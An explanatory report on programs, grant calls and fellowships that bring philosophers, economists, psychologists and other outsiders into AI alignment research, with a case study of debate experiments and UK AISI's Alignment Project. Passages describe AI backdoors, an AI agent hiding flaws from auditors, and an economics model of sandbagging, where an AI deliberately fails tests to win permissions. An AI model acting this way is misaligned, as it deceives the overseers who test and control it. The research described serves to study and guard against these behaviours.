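# Fellowships, grants and workshops that bring researchers from other disciplines into AI alignment

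## What these programs are and why they exist

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Their work is part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing serious harm from AI. Most of them come from machine learning, the branch of computer science in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since about 2019, nonprofits, governments and AI companies have funded programs to bring in philosophers, physicists, mathematicians, biologists, economists, lawyers and others. A cross-disciplinary program is any grant call, workshop, course, fellowship or residency that aims to bring such people into alignment research. A participant's home field is the discipline in which they trained and have a reputation.

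### What alignment research is

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Askell, then researchers at OpenAI, uses a social media news feed as a familiar example of a misaligned system. Suppose a company wants its feed to show people posts they would, on reflection, be glad to have read. Nobody can write a rule that picks out those posts, and asking every user about every post would cost too much. The company has records of what people clicked and liked, so its engineers train the feed on those instead. The software predicts which posts a user will click, puts them at the top, and adjusts itself when a prediction is wrong. As a result, posts that provoke quick, angry clicks rise. The feed works as the engineers built it, but users get something they did not ask for and may regret. A better prediction algorithm would not help, because it would only predict clicks more accurately.

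Irving and Askell expect the problem to grow as systems become more capable, because people will give them more important tasks in hiring, medicine or public policy. A capable system can also give answers that sound right but are wrong in ways that are hard to spot. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a system trained on human judgments may have no standard for truth apart from the answers people rate highly. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also includes the question of how people keep control over a system once it is running as part of alignment research.

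Three kinds of alignment research differ a good deal in what they ask of a newcomer.

Prosaic alignment is alignment work on systems built with today's machine-learning methods. In one common technique, people compare many pairs of actions or answers and choose the better one in each pair. Researchers train a model to predict these choices, then train the AI system to do what the model predicts people will prefer. Anyone who wants to improve on this technique has to know how such training works in practice.

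Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. A network consists of a very large set of numbers. Training sets these numbers automatically, so researchers have to work out afterwards which parts do what. The work resembles neuroscience, except that researchers can read and alter every unit.

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. Researchers ask, for example, what it means for a system to have a goal, and how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. They rely more on proof and argument than on experiment, so a mathematician or philosopher can start with little knowledge of machine learning.

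### Why most of its researchers come from machine learning

The systems in question are neural networks, so a researcher who wants to try an idea on one has to be able to train it, or at least examine its inner workings. Employers therefore look for these skills, sometimes even when the job is about people. *Social scientists interested in AI safety*, an essay by a computational cognitive scientist, includes one applicant's account of applying to Google DeepMind for a post helping with experiments on human subjects. According to the applicant, the early rounds covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, with no question about human-subject research. The cognitive scientist found this unsurprising.

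The field is also small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents in September 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. It classed only two organizations, with ten people between them, as "interdisciplinary". The total is probably too low. It covers organizations known for safety work, and a commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that it missed many academics and counted ten people at the center when there were closer to eighteen.

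Published work leans the same way. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, excluding the last conference of 2026. It found 2,328 on AI safety, of which 657 were about interpretability, 457 about alignment training (the nearest category to prosaic alignment) and 27 about agent foundations. These counts leave out the workshop papers, preprints and blog posts in which much safety research appears, and they may well understate agent foundations the most. Even so, AI safety is a small field, and philosophers and mathematicians who join it to work on agent foundations are entering a small part of it.

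### The recruiters' reasoning and the doubts about it

The case for a cross-disciplinary program depends on four claims: other fields have methods that alignment research needs, researchers in those fields do not move into alignment without help, a program can bring them in at an acceptable cost, and enough of them will then do useful work. All four must be true, and a sceptic can dispute any of them.

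The claim with the most official backing is that other fields have relevant methods. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute arranged its research agenda as a set of questions for particular disciplines. The British government's notice for *The Alignment Project*, the grant program that goes with the agenda, states that progress "won't come from one discipline alone". The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT hold one of the grants and are applying mechanism design, the economics of rules and incentives, to the control of AI systems. Irving and Askell made a similar case in 2019 for people who can run careful experiments on human judgment. The essay *Social scientists interested in AI safety* is more sceptical. Its author would rather recruit from mathematics and theory, and would find the claim more convincing if more of the best alignment researchers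 had a background in social science.

Researchers who want to move into alignment by themselves face several obstacles. A biologist, for example, has to learn an unfamiliar vocabulary, find someone to work with, and explain to a biology department why the next paper will not be about biology. A sceptic would answer that plenty of researchers make the move anyway. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, observed in its 2026 call for residents that many senior machine-learning researchers, including many of its own, started out as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, 2026) reports that a growing number of AI companies now hire philosophers directly. A count of conference papers can also be read as support for the sceptic. Safety organizations and funders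 were involved in 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 that *How much of ML research is about AI safety* could check for 2026.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic was describing how people had entered machine learning in general over many years. The conference papers all passed review at machine-learning venues, so most of the newcomers behind them are probably machine-learning researchers who changed topic. The philosophers are the sceptic's best evidence, but a few posts at AI companies do little for a physicist or a legal scholar at a university. The doubt still matters to funders, because money spent on people who would have come anyway buys nothing. A program's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

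How much spending is acceptable depends on the program. The Alignment Project's first round gave over £27 million to over 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each. The summer and winter fellowships of PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) pay each fellow a stipend of about $9,000 for three months, not counting housing, meals, flights and staff. A sceptic would also count the hours of the mentors, the experienced alignment researchers who guide participants' projects, and would ask whether people who already know machine learning would sooner produce enough useful work to justify that time.

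Programs' own evidence that they produce useful work is mostly a list of where their alumni went. PIBBSS has over 73 alumni, and *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* names Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and Harvard among their destinations. This shows that some fellows did well, but it doesn't show retention, the share of participants still doing alignment work at a stated time after the program. Sceptics suspect that people whose main interests lie near the core of the problem will do better work on it than people recruited from further away. *Social scientists interested in AI safety* supports this with its author's own case. The author went into psychology to learn how humans work, so running human experiments that imitate AI systems, or doing theory with social science as a sideline, sounded "not fun", and a stipend does not change what a person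 finds interesting.

Despite these doubts, the same essay is open to anyone with a bent for theoretical alignment work, whatever their degree, and supports PIBBSS to the extent that the program finds mathematically inclined people who happen to be in social science. It disagrees with the recruiters largely about which disciplines to search first.

### Five instruments

Funders and organizers act on this reasoning in five main ways. In a grant call, also known as a request for proposals, a funder publicly describes the research it wants and invites applications. A workshop or taught course introduces people to the subject. A fellowship is a paid, fixed-term research placement with a cohort and usually a mentor. A single-discipline fellowship recruits its cohort from one home field. A residency is a paid visiting placement for established researchers.

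The table gives one or two recent examples of each. The grant figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's page *The Alignment Project*, and the figures for the single-discipline fellowship come from Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*. Cleverhack's directory *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (4 November 2026) is the source for the details of ARENA, which runs a course for engineers in London, and MATS, the largest research-training program in technical AI safety.

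| Instrument | Typical length | Payment | Seniority | What it asks of the participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant call (The Alignment Project) | As long as the project runs | £50,000 to £1 million per project | Researchers who can lead a project | A proposal with a plan and a budget, then the research itself |
| Workshop or taught course (ARENA) | 4–5 weeks | Travel, visa, lodging and meals | Any, with Python and basic university mathematics | Full attendance in London |
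| Fellowship (PIBBSS, MATS) | About 3 months | PIBBSS: $3,000 a month; MATS: $1,250 a week; both add housing or help with it | PIBBSS: PhD students and postdocs, or similar experience | Full-time research with a mentor |
| Single-discipline fellowship (Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship) | 4 months | $100,000–$167,000 in total | A PhD, finished or nearly so, or similar experience | A defined project in the fellow's own field, using Claude |
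| Residency (Anthropic, MATS) | Anthropic: 6 weeks, 3 months or 6 months; MATS: 6–24 months | Anthropic: $350,000–$500,000 a year, pro rata; MATS: $155,000–$285,000 a year | Anthropic: professors, technical founders, staff-level engineers; MATS: no set rank | Anthropic: work on a problem its researchers outline; MATS: an agenda of the resident's own |

Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship only partly fits its category. It admits people from philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law and gives each a project in their own field. Much of the work is testing and improving how well Claude reasons about, for example, legal questions, which may help alignment but is also product development.

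Pay varies widely. A six-month Anthropic resident at the bottom of the scale earns $175,000, while a PIBBSS fellow receives $3,000 a month for three months, plus free housing. The two programs are meant for different people. A doctoral student can live on the PIBBSS stipend, but a professor with a family and a mortgage usually cannot. Anthropic built the residency on its Fellows Program, which began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people.

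Programs also differ in how much participants have to give up. An academic with a grant can keep a university post and carry on teaching. A course takes a month. Anthropic prefers its residents to work in San Francisco and wants them to be able to continue in AI research full-time afterwards, which for a tenured professor may mean resigning. Some organizers link a less demanding program to a more demanding one. In *Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*, Principles of Intelligence, the organization behind PIBBSS, offers both a taught course that broadly introduces technical alignment and three months of mentored research, all in person in London.

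These programs are hard to get into. Cleverhack cites a May 2026 estimate that selective full-time AI safety programs accept 3–10% of applicants and that the Anthropic Fellows Program accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000. Those figures cover AI safety programs in general, where an outsider often competes with people from machine learning. Grant calls are also irregular. The UK AI Security Institute first told applicants to expect a new round of The Alignment Project in summer 2026, but now says on its page that a similar program that year is unlikely.

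### Chronology, 2019 to December 2026

- 19 February 2019: *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*
- 2021: MATS
- Summer 2022: first PIBBSS fellowship
- 2023: Center for AI Safety Philosophy Fellowship
- December 2024: Anthropic Fellows Program
- 30 July 2025: The Alignment Project
- February 2026: first 60 Alignment Project grants
- Summer 2026: PIBBSS fellowship, London
- Autumn 2026: Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship (call for applications)
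- 5 October to 6 November 2026: ARENA 9.0, London
- 31 October 2026: MATS Residency, deadline for the winter 2027 intake
- November 2026: first PIBBSS winter fellowship, Cape Town
- 22 November 2026: Anthropic Residency, application deadline
- 16 December 2026: Iliad Fellowship, deadline for the February 2027 cohort

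## Choosing a discipline and writing the appeal to it

Recruitment usually begins with an appeal in a paper, talk or web page that explains to members of a discipline why alignment research needs them and what they could do. Organizers can choose a discipline they admire and look for a use for it, or they can start with a question that alignment researchers cannot answer and ask who could. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) takes the second approach. Its alignment team sketches the argument that a system is safe, looks for gaps, and tries to restate each gap as a well-defined problem in an existing field.

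*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also began with a question, and researchers have now been running experiments on it for seven years.

### The argument of 2019

An AI system that learns what people want by asking them depends on the quality of their answers. According to Irving and Askell, people answer badly because they have biases, they lack specialist knowledge, and some problems are too large for anyone to work through. The right answer can also depend on the community. For example, how much of an entrusted sum a person should return varies between groups. Irving and Askell therefore aimed for the answer a person would give with full information, unlimited time and an awareness of their own biases. Nobody can observe that answer directly, so a training method has to approximate it.

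Irving and Askell examined a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and engineers train both systems to win. Suppose someone asks where to go on vacation, and one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange even if both facts are new to them. Irving and Askell hypothesized that, between very good debaters, the most convincing case is true and useful, because an opponent can expose a false one.

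Debate will lead judges to better answers if they drop a bias once someone points it out, but to worse ones if they welcome arguments that flatter their prejudices, because the AI systems will learn to supply those arguments. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they did not know whether people are above that threshold.

That is an empirical question about people, and social scientists had already studied a similar one. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some amateurs forecast world events better than many professionals, and that brief training still improved forecasts a year or two later. Perhaps researchers could find or train good judges of debates in the same way.

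In 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that two people debate in place of the machines, with a human judge. This is a social science experiment, which a psychologist could run without any machine learning. Irving and Askell concluded that alignment lacked people who knew how to design such experiments.

### The example experiments

Their simplest example uses a photograph of a cat or a dog that both debaters can see but the judge cannot. One debater tells the truth about the animal and the other lies. They argue by drawing rectangles on a blank frame and describing what is inside them. At the end, each may show the judge a single pixel, the only evidence that cannot be false. In one game the honest debater pointed to a long, floppy ear, and the liar called part of it a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater replied that the rest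 of the cat's head would then have to be in an area that contained only brick. An honest debater can force the dispute into smaller and smaller areas until one pixel exposes the lie.

The honest player usually won in informal games, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result because a judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. A human liar would struggle with this, but an AI system might not. They wanted experimenters who knew how to rule out these giveaways.

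They also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with a layperson as judge. In one, the judge misunderstood the question, the honest debater didn't notice, and the judge picked the liar. In the next debate they let the judge ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it chose correctly. These trials among colleagues prove little about people in general, but they gave psychologists something specific to improve.

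### What followed

OpenAI's announcement of *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* invited social scientists to apply for full-time posts. OpenAI researchers also helped organize a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Margaret Levi and Federica Carugati. There seems to be no public record of how many social scientists OpenAI hired. The work required people who could both design experiments on humans and collaborate with machine-learning researchers, a narrower group than the title suggested. A computational cognitive scientist who fitted that description later estimated that the whole field had zero to two such openings a year.

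The experiments started quickly. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the human debates that their team at OpenAI, which included Irving, ran in the second half of 2019. They first planned to show transcripts to many online crowd workers and compare the workers' accuracy with and without the debate, a design familiar to psychologists. They gave it up, partly because crowd workers rushed. They switched to able, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still did not work reliably.

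The team then set a target for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles. One was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts.

Dishonest debaters got around one set of rules after another. In free debate they dodged questions and steered attention away from weak points. When the team made both sides narrow the dispute to a single claim, dishonest debaters worded theirs vaguely and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. The team then added cross-examination, in which a debater questions several copies of the opponent, who cannot confer, and shows the judge any contradictions. Human debaters can only approximate this, for instance by playing in teams of two. The team still had no answer to a dishonest debater who built an argument so large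 that the honest one knew it contained a flaw but could not say where.

The 2019 paper had said that negative results would be valuable, and these were. They also changed the job, because a team that rewrites the rules of a game after every few rounds has less use for a specialist in large controlled experiments, at least until the rules settle.

In early experiments elsewhere, human debates of one or two turns also did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues instead let the judge decide when to end the debate. Their debaters had read a science-fiction story and could quote short passages from it to a judge who had not read it. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser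 who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The participants were 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team and six of the researchers, so the result may not hold for ordinary judges.

In the same study, debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing, but AI debaters soon improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after a debate between AI systems than after hearing one AI adviser. The 2019 appeal had been so easy to act on because people could play the part of the machines. Experiments no longer needed them to do so, but the question about judges was still relevant.

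Two later studies tested people who started with the wrong belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while AI judges imitating people with similar backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. If this result held generally, human judges would matter less than Irving and Askell supposed.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found otherwise. They ran five experiments with a total of 507 people, on subjects such as supersonic aircraft, and chose participants so that about half began with the wrong general belief. Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not help. AI judges became more accurate in some settings and less accurate in others. The experiments also bear on the 2019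 paper's question of whether several judges do better than one. The accuracy of groups using weighted votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These are real gains, but each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Judging correctly 57.6% of the time is far below the 90% that the OpenAI team thought necessary. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, with scores rising from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so this is no evidence that it did.

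After OpenAI, Irving worked at DeepMind and then became chief scientist of UK AISI. In August 2025 the institute published *Cognitive Science*, part of The Alignment Project's discipline-by-discipline agenda, with problems "inspired by" the 2019 paper. Its appeal is far more practical than that paper's. One problem is whether giving human ratings more weight when the rater is confident improves training. Another is for newcomers to test whether cross-examination helps in new human experiments, since later studies, such as the one at New York University, had left it out.

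*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues including Irving, widened the argument from debate to every stage at which people supervise AI systems. It names five bottlenecks, including limited attention and conflicting values. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris and colleagues, is a proposal for a half-day workshop for cognitive scientists, published in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 meeting. It says that cognitive science had so far had "a limited role" in shaping advanced AI systems. After seven years, then, the first appeal had produced a line of experiments but had not yet brought large numbers of social scientists into the field.

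### Appeals to lawyers, economists and mathematicians

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) claims that alignment researchers have largely overlooked law, which faces the same problem. Lawmakers also write general rules for situations they cannot foresee and rely on others to apply them faithfully. The paper sets out three lines of work: making AI systems comply with the content of law, adapting methods of legal interpretation to guide their decisions, and using legal concepts as models for reliability and trust. For instance, an AI system that markets a product would refrain from fraud whether or not fraud law applies to AI systems. The paper calls legal alignment only a "lower bound" on good behavior and notes that concepts such as criminal intent may not fit a machine.

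Cuéllar, who helped to lead the Stanford workshop in 2019, is one of the paper's 17 authors. There is some sign that other legal scholars are responding. In July 2026, Frazier and Cox (2026) recorded an interview for *Scaling Laws* at a workshop on law-following AI, about a forthcoming article by Cox, a law professor at Fordham. The Institute for Law & AI, where one of the 17 authors works, held the workshop, so the interview is better evidence of an active circle than of newcomers arriving because of the paper.

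Appeals to economists have differed widely. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) told them that they already had a theory of alignment. Welfare economics studies how to combine many people's preferences, which an AI system that serves many people also has to do. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues instead that AI companies work within an economic system that is itself misaligned with human wellbeing. It calls on economists, especially those who doubt that growth should remain the goal, to develop an economics for a world with human-level AI. The 2018 paper gives theorists a known problem in a new setting, while the 2026 paper asks readers to help found a field. The 2018 paper reached at least some lawyers, since Kolt and colleagues cite it for a parallel between law and alignment. The Yale and MIT economists who now hold an Alignment Project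 grant are working on a problem about as specific as the 2018 paper's, though they may never have read either paper.

Inviting researchers from a field such as mathematics does little good when nobody maintains a list of problems for them to work on. A commenter on *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* recalls that around 2012 to 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organization, often described alignment as "more of a math problem" than a programming problem. MIRI then largely gave up on completing its technical agenda in time, and the commenter no longer knew which of its problems were still open and important.

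More recent appeals to mathematicians have tried other approaches. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, from ARIA, the British government's research agency for high-risk projects, points to a gap in the work of the leading AI companies, which do not aim for guarantees that resemble proofs. *Announcing* (2026), from Iliad, an organization for applied mathematics in alignment, makes almost no argument. It gives dates and deadlines for Iliad's courses and fellowship, offers fellows an allowance of $6,000 a month, and says that applicants are selected by "estimated mathematical strength". This suits mathematicians who already want to come but does little to persuade others.

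### How appeals fail

The most tempting mistake is to rely on a loose analogy. Neural networks resemble brains, markets and ecosystems in some respects, but a neuroscientist or an economist cannot tell from the resemblance what to do. A useful comparison includes a method and shows where that method may fail. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, the write-up of a talk that Irving gave to researchers from several fields in October 2025, recommends stating problems in the language of each discipline and saying explicitly what each simplified version leaves out.

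A good argument can still fail to recruit researchers if no job or grant comes with it. Young researchers face the greatest risk, because they may spend a year on a subject that their department does not reward. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, discussed with a physicist named Kaplan whether to approach physicists early or late in their careers. It also considered a conference, research grants and a summer program for undergraduates. A grant may be enough for a professor, but a recent PhD also needs to know who might employ them when the grant ends.

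These cases suggest five checks to make before publishing an appeal.

1. Does it ask a question that the home field recognizes? "Can people tell which of two experts is lying?" is a question for psychologists even if they have no interest in AI.
2. Does it name a method that carries over? *Can we trust the judge* proposes signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well a person can tell two things apart from how inclined the person is to choose one of them. The appeal should also mention any change of purpose. Most social scientists study how people ordinarily behave, whereas alignment researchers may train judges or dismiss the poor ones.
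3. Can a newcomer finish a first project in months? The New York University debates took about a year, from pilots in autumn 2022 to the last data in August 2023. A smaller start is possible. *AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, a hackathon, accepted a written proposal or a review that linked an idea in physics to one in AI.
4. Where could the newcomer publish the result? Carro and colleagues' paper went to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, which may count for little in a psychology department. The Cognitive Science Society's proceedings would count for more.
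5. Whom should an interested reader write to? The 2019 paper listed institutions. Kolt and colleagues give one author's email address, and UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* ends with a form for would-be collaborators and a link to grants of up to £200,000.

### A weak appeal and its repair

Here is an invented appeal to ecologists.

> Ecologists are experts in how complex systems stay in balance. An AI system is also a complex system, with billions of interacting parts, and it will soon be part of our environment. Alignment urgently needs an ecological perspective. If you care about the future, we hope you'll get involved.

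It fails all five checks. Its only link between ecology and AI is the word "complex", and it mentions a perspective but no method. A willing ecologist would not know what to do next or whom to ask.

To repair it, the organizers have to start from a problem. UK AISI's page for cognitive scientists includes a suitable one, which is to estimate how much human auditors miss when they check AI agents' work for dangerous actions. Companies may rely on these auditors, but auditors find it hard to stay alert when almost all the work they see is harmless.

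> When two surveyors search a wood for the same species, ecologists use the overlap between their records to estimate how many animals both missed. We want to know whether the same method can estimate how many flaws reviewers miss in code written by AI agents. We will plant a known number of flaws, so you can compare your estimate with the true number. We have two paid six-month posts, and you do not need to know machine learning. The first experiment should take three months, and we plan to submit it to a journal of statistical ecology. We cannot promise a job afterwards, but we will help you apply for grants. You can write to Maria Holm, who runs the project.

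Suppose one auditor finds 20 flaws in some code, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first auditor caught 10 of the second's 15, or two-thirds. If the first auditor catches two-thirds of all flaws, then the total is about 30. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 20 × 15 ÷ 10. The auditors found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain undiscovered.

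The calculation assumes that the auditors work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If some flaws are hard for everyone, both auditors will tend to find the same easy ones and the estimate will be too low. An AI agent that hides its flaws on purpose would make this worse. Ecologists have the same problem with animals that avoid traps, and they could contribute the statistical models they use for it when the simple calculation fails.

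The repaired appeal still has a weakness because the money stops after six months. An ecologist with a permanent post could treat the project as a sabbatical, but someone just out of a doctorate might reasonably turn it down.

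## Writing a grant call for scientists outside machine learning

A six-month post is a risk for a young ecologist with no job to go back to. Most grant calls avoid that risk by paying people who already have jobs. A professor who wins a grant stays at the same university with the same students and spends part of the week on a new problem. The grant usually pays for junior researchers too, so it can bring in several people. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a machine-learning institute in Tübingen, announced that a two-year alignment grant would pay five of its researchers to work full time.

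The arrangement is also easy to abuse, because a researcher who keeps the same office, colleagues and methods can keep the same project and call it alignment research. A funder has to require enough to change what researchers work on without asking so much that outsiders don't apply.

### The Alignment Project's research agenda

UK AISI opened The Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and foundations, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences, one of the backers, said the fund was meant both to speed up leading alignment researchers and to attract "brilliant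 minds from other fields".

Researchers could apply for £50,000 to £1 million in funding and for part of a pool of up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services cloud computing credits. UK AISI also offered them an alignment researcher to discuss the work with. Companies could receive investment in exchange for shares.

The call has eleven research areas. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the UK AI Security Institute says it picked areas it thinks the AI safety community "currently underrates". Five are mainly for people outside machine learning: cryptography and information theory, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, and cognitive science. Machine-learning researchers have the advantage in the other six, which are learning theory, reinforcement learning, interpretability, benchmark design, post-training methods and AI control, the study of how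 to use an AI system safely even if it is misaligned. Each area has its own page of problems, with reasons they matter and a reading list. The institute advised readers to go straight to their own field and welcomed proposals on problems it had not listed.

One problem for cryptographers concerns backdoors, which are hidden changes that make an AI system misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. Tests without the trigger don't reveal them. Cryptographers have shown how to insert a backdoor that nobody can detect, as long as a certain mathematical problem is as hard as they believe. Their method needs a network with a special algebraic structure. In *Information Theory and Cryptography*, UK AISI asks whether a more general method exists. If it does, inspecting a finished model can't rule out a backdoor, and developers will need some other safeguard.

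Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that an employer who does not know everything a worker could do gets the best guaranteed outcome by paying the worker a fixed share of what the work earns. His proof assumes that the worker has no way to do the employer severe harm, such as sabotage, but an AI agent might have one. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, UK AISI therefore asks economists to find the best arrangement when anything that makes harm less likely also makes the agent less useful.

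Complexity theorists study how much computation a problem requires. Their sample problem stems from the oversized arguments that helped dishonest debaters in OpenAI's experiments. In a newer design called prover-estimator debate, one AI system breaks its answer into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Its inventors proved that a good estimator exists, but the algorithm in their proof takes exponential time, so it is useless for large problems. UK AISI thinks the exponential time is probably unavoidable and, in *Computational Complexity Theory*, asks for a proof or a counterexample, which a theorist can work on without training a neural network.

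### The first round

The UK AI Security Institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and funded 60, or about 7.5%. Reviewers rejected about seven in eight applications on the short first form, leaving a shortlist of 101, of which about six in ten won a grant. The winning projects came from only eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

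It is less clear how much money the 60 projects received. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, as the total funding available, and it was still planning another round. On the programme's main page, UK AISI now says it awarded over £27 million in the first round alone, which would make the average grant about £450,000. If it had spent only the original £15 million, the average would have been £250,000. The main page is more recent and more explicit, but it is safest to treat £450,000 as an upper estimate, because the total may also include computing credits and money that UK AISI held back.

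UK AISI says that the projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, but its announcement gives no count by field. In their announcements, UK AISI and four of the recipients' institutions describe nine of the projects. People from outside computer science clearly lead three of these:

- Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, the Yale and MIT economists, are working on mechanism design.
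- Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak, also economists, are studying trust and misalignment between people and AI systems, according to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics.
- Eva Silverstein, a Stanford physicist, is working with Surya Ganguli on making the results of AI training more predictable.

Two more awardees could count as either outsiders or insiders. Ben Van Roy is in Stanford's management science department and John Duchi is partly in statistics, but both have long worked on machine learning. Van Roy will model how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and Duchi will study what data an agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The other four projects belong to established AI researchers: the ELLIS group, the nonprofit LawZero, and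 two holders of Canadian AI chairs. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, announced the chairholders' awards. These nine projects are a poor sample of the round's 60 because they are ones somebody chose to publicize, so the share of outsiders in the whole round could be quite different.

Applications are still closed after the first round, and a new round in 2026 remains unlikely, though UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who missed the first round have to find another funder or wait.

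### A paper from the economists' grant

In September 2026, Bergemann, Koh and Morris published *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, which presents early results from their grant. One of its examples is sandbagging, in which an AI system deliberately does badly on a test so that people underestimate it.

In the model, the best action for the human is θ, which depends on the circumstances. An agent takes action *a*, and the human loses (*a* − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent has a bias, *b*, and loses (*a* − θ − *b*)², so if left alone it would choose θ + *b*. The human knows neither the bias nor what the agent can do. Before putting the agent to work, the human tests it and then decides which actions to permit. An agent can deliberately fail a test it could pass, but it cannot pass a test that is too hard for it.

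The value of testing then depends on whether more capable agents are more or less biased. If they are less biased, the human can give more freedom to agents that pass harder tests, and a capable agent has no reason to hide its ability. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the human does as well in this case as if the agent's bias and ability were known from the start. If more capable agents are more biased, a capable agent would pretend to be weak to get the permissions meant for a weaker, better-behaved one. The human then gains nothing from testing and should permit the same actions to every agent.

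AI companies already decide how widely to release a model partly on the basis of tests, so the result gives them something specific to find out, namely which case they are in. Bergemann and colleagues call their own model oversimplified and hope it will lead to empirical work. The paper attracted attention outside alignment. *What transactive energy already knows*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, describes it as going viral on social media.

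The paper also gives some idea of how the economists came to the subject. UK AISI's page for economists cites Bergemann and Morris's earlier work as a source of useful tools, so they could see at once where they might fit in. In the acknowledgments, they thank Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, the 2018 appeal to economists. The third author, Andrew Koh, has posts at both Google DeepMind and Columbia. A team with one member who knows the AI side may find it easier to start than a team of all outsiders.

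The same fund also pays for ordinary machine-learning research, such as *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) also funded.

### Calls with other aims

The wording of a call strongly influences who answers it. In April 2022 Open Philanthropy made awards from a call for alignment projects that worked with deep learning systems, meaning large neural networks. It first reported awards of $14,459,002 in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* and later raised the total to $15,700,072. The updated list names 23 recipients, nearly all of whom already worked in machine learning or a neighboring part of computer science, including Chelsea Finn at Stanford, Dan Klein at Berkeley and Roger Grosse at Toronto. Among the recipients, David Blei and Victor Veitch are also statisticians, and Ganguli trained as a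 physicist.

This was a reasonable result for a call for experiments on neural networks. The call brought machine-learning professors into alignment, and some of them continued in the field. David Bau of Northeastern University, for example, later received another $562,128 over two years for work on interpreting language models. A physicist or economist without experience in neural-network experiments had little to offer, because the call specified the tools as well as the goal. Ganguli now shares Silverstein's grant from The Alignment Project, so at least one physicist in that program's first round had already received alignment funding.

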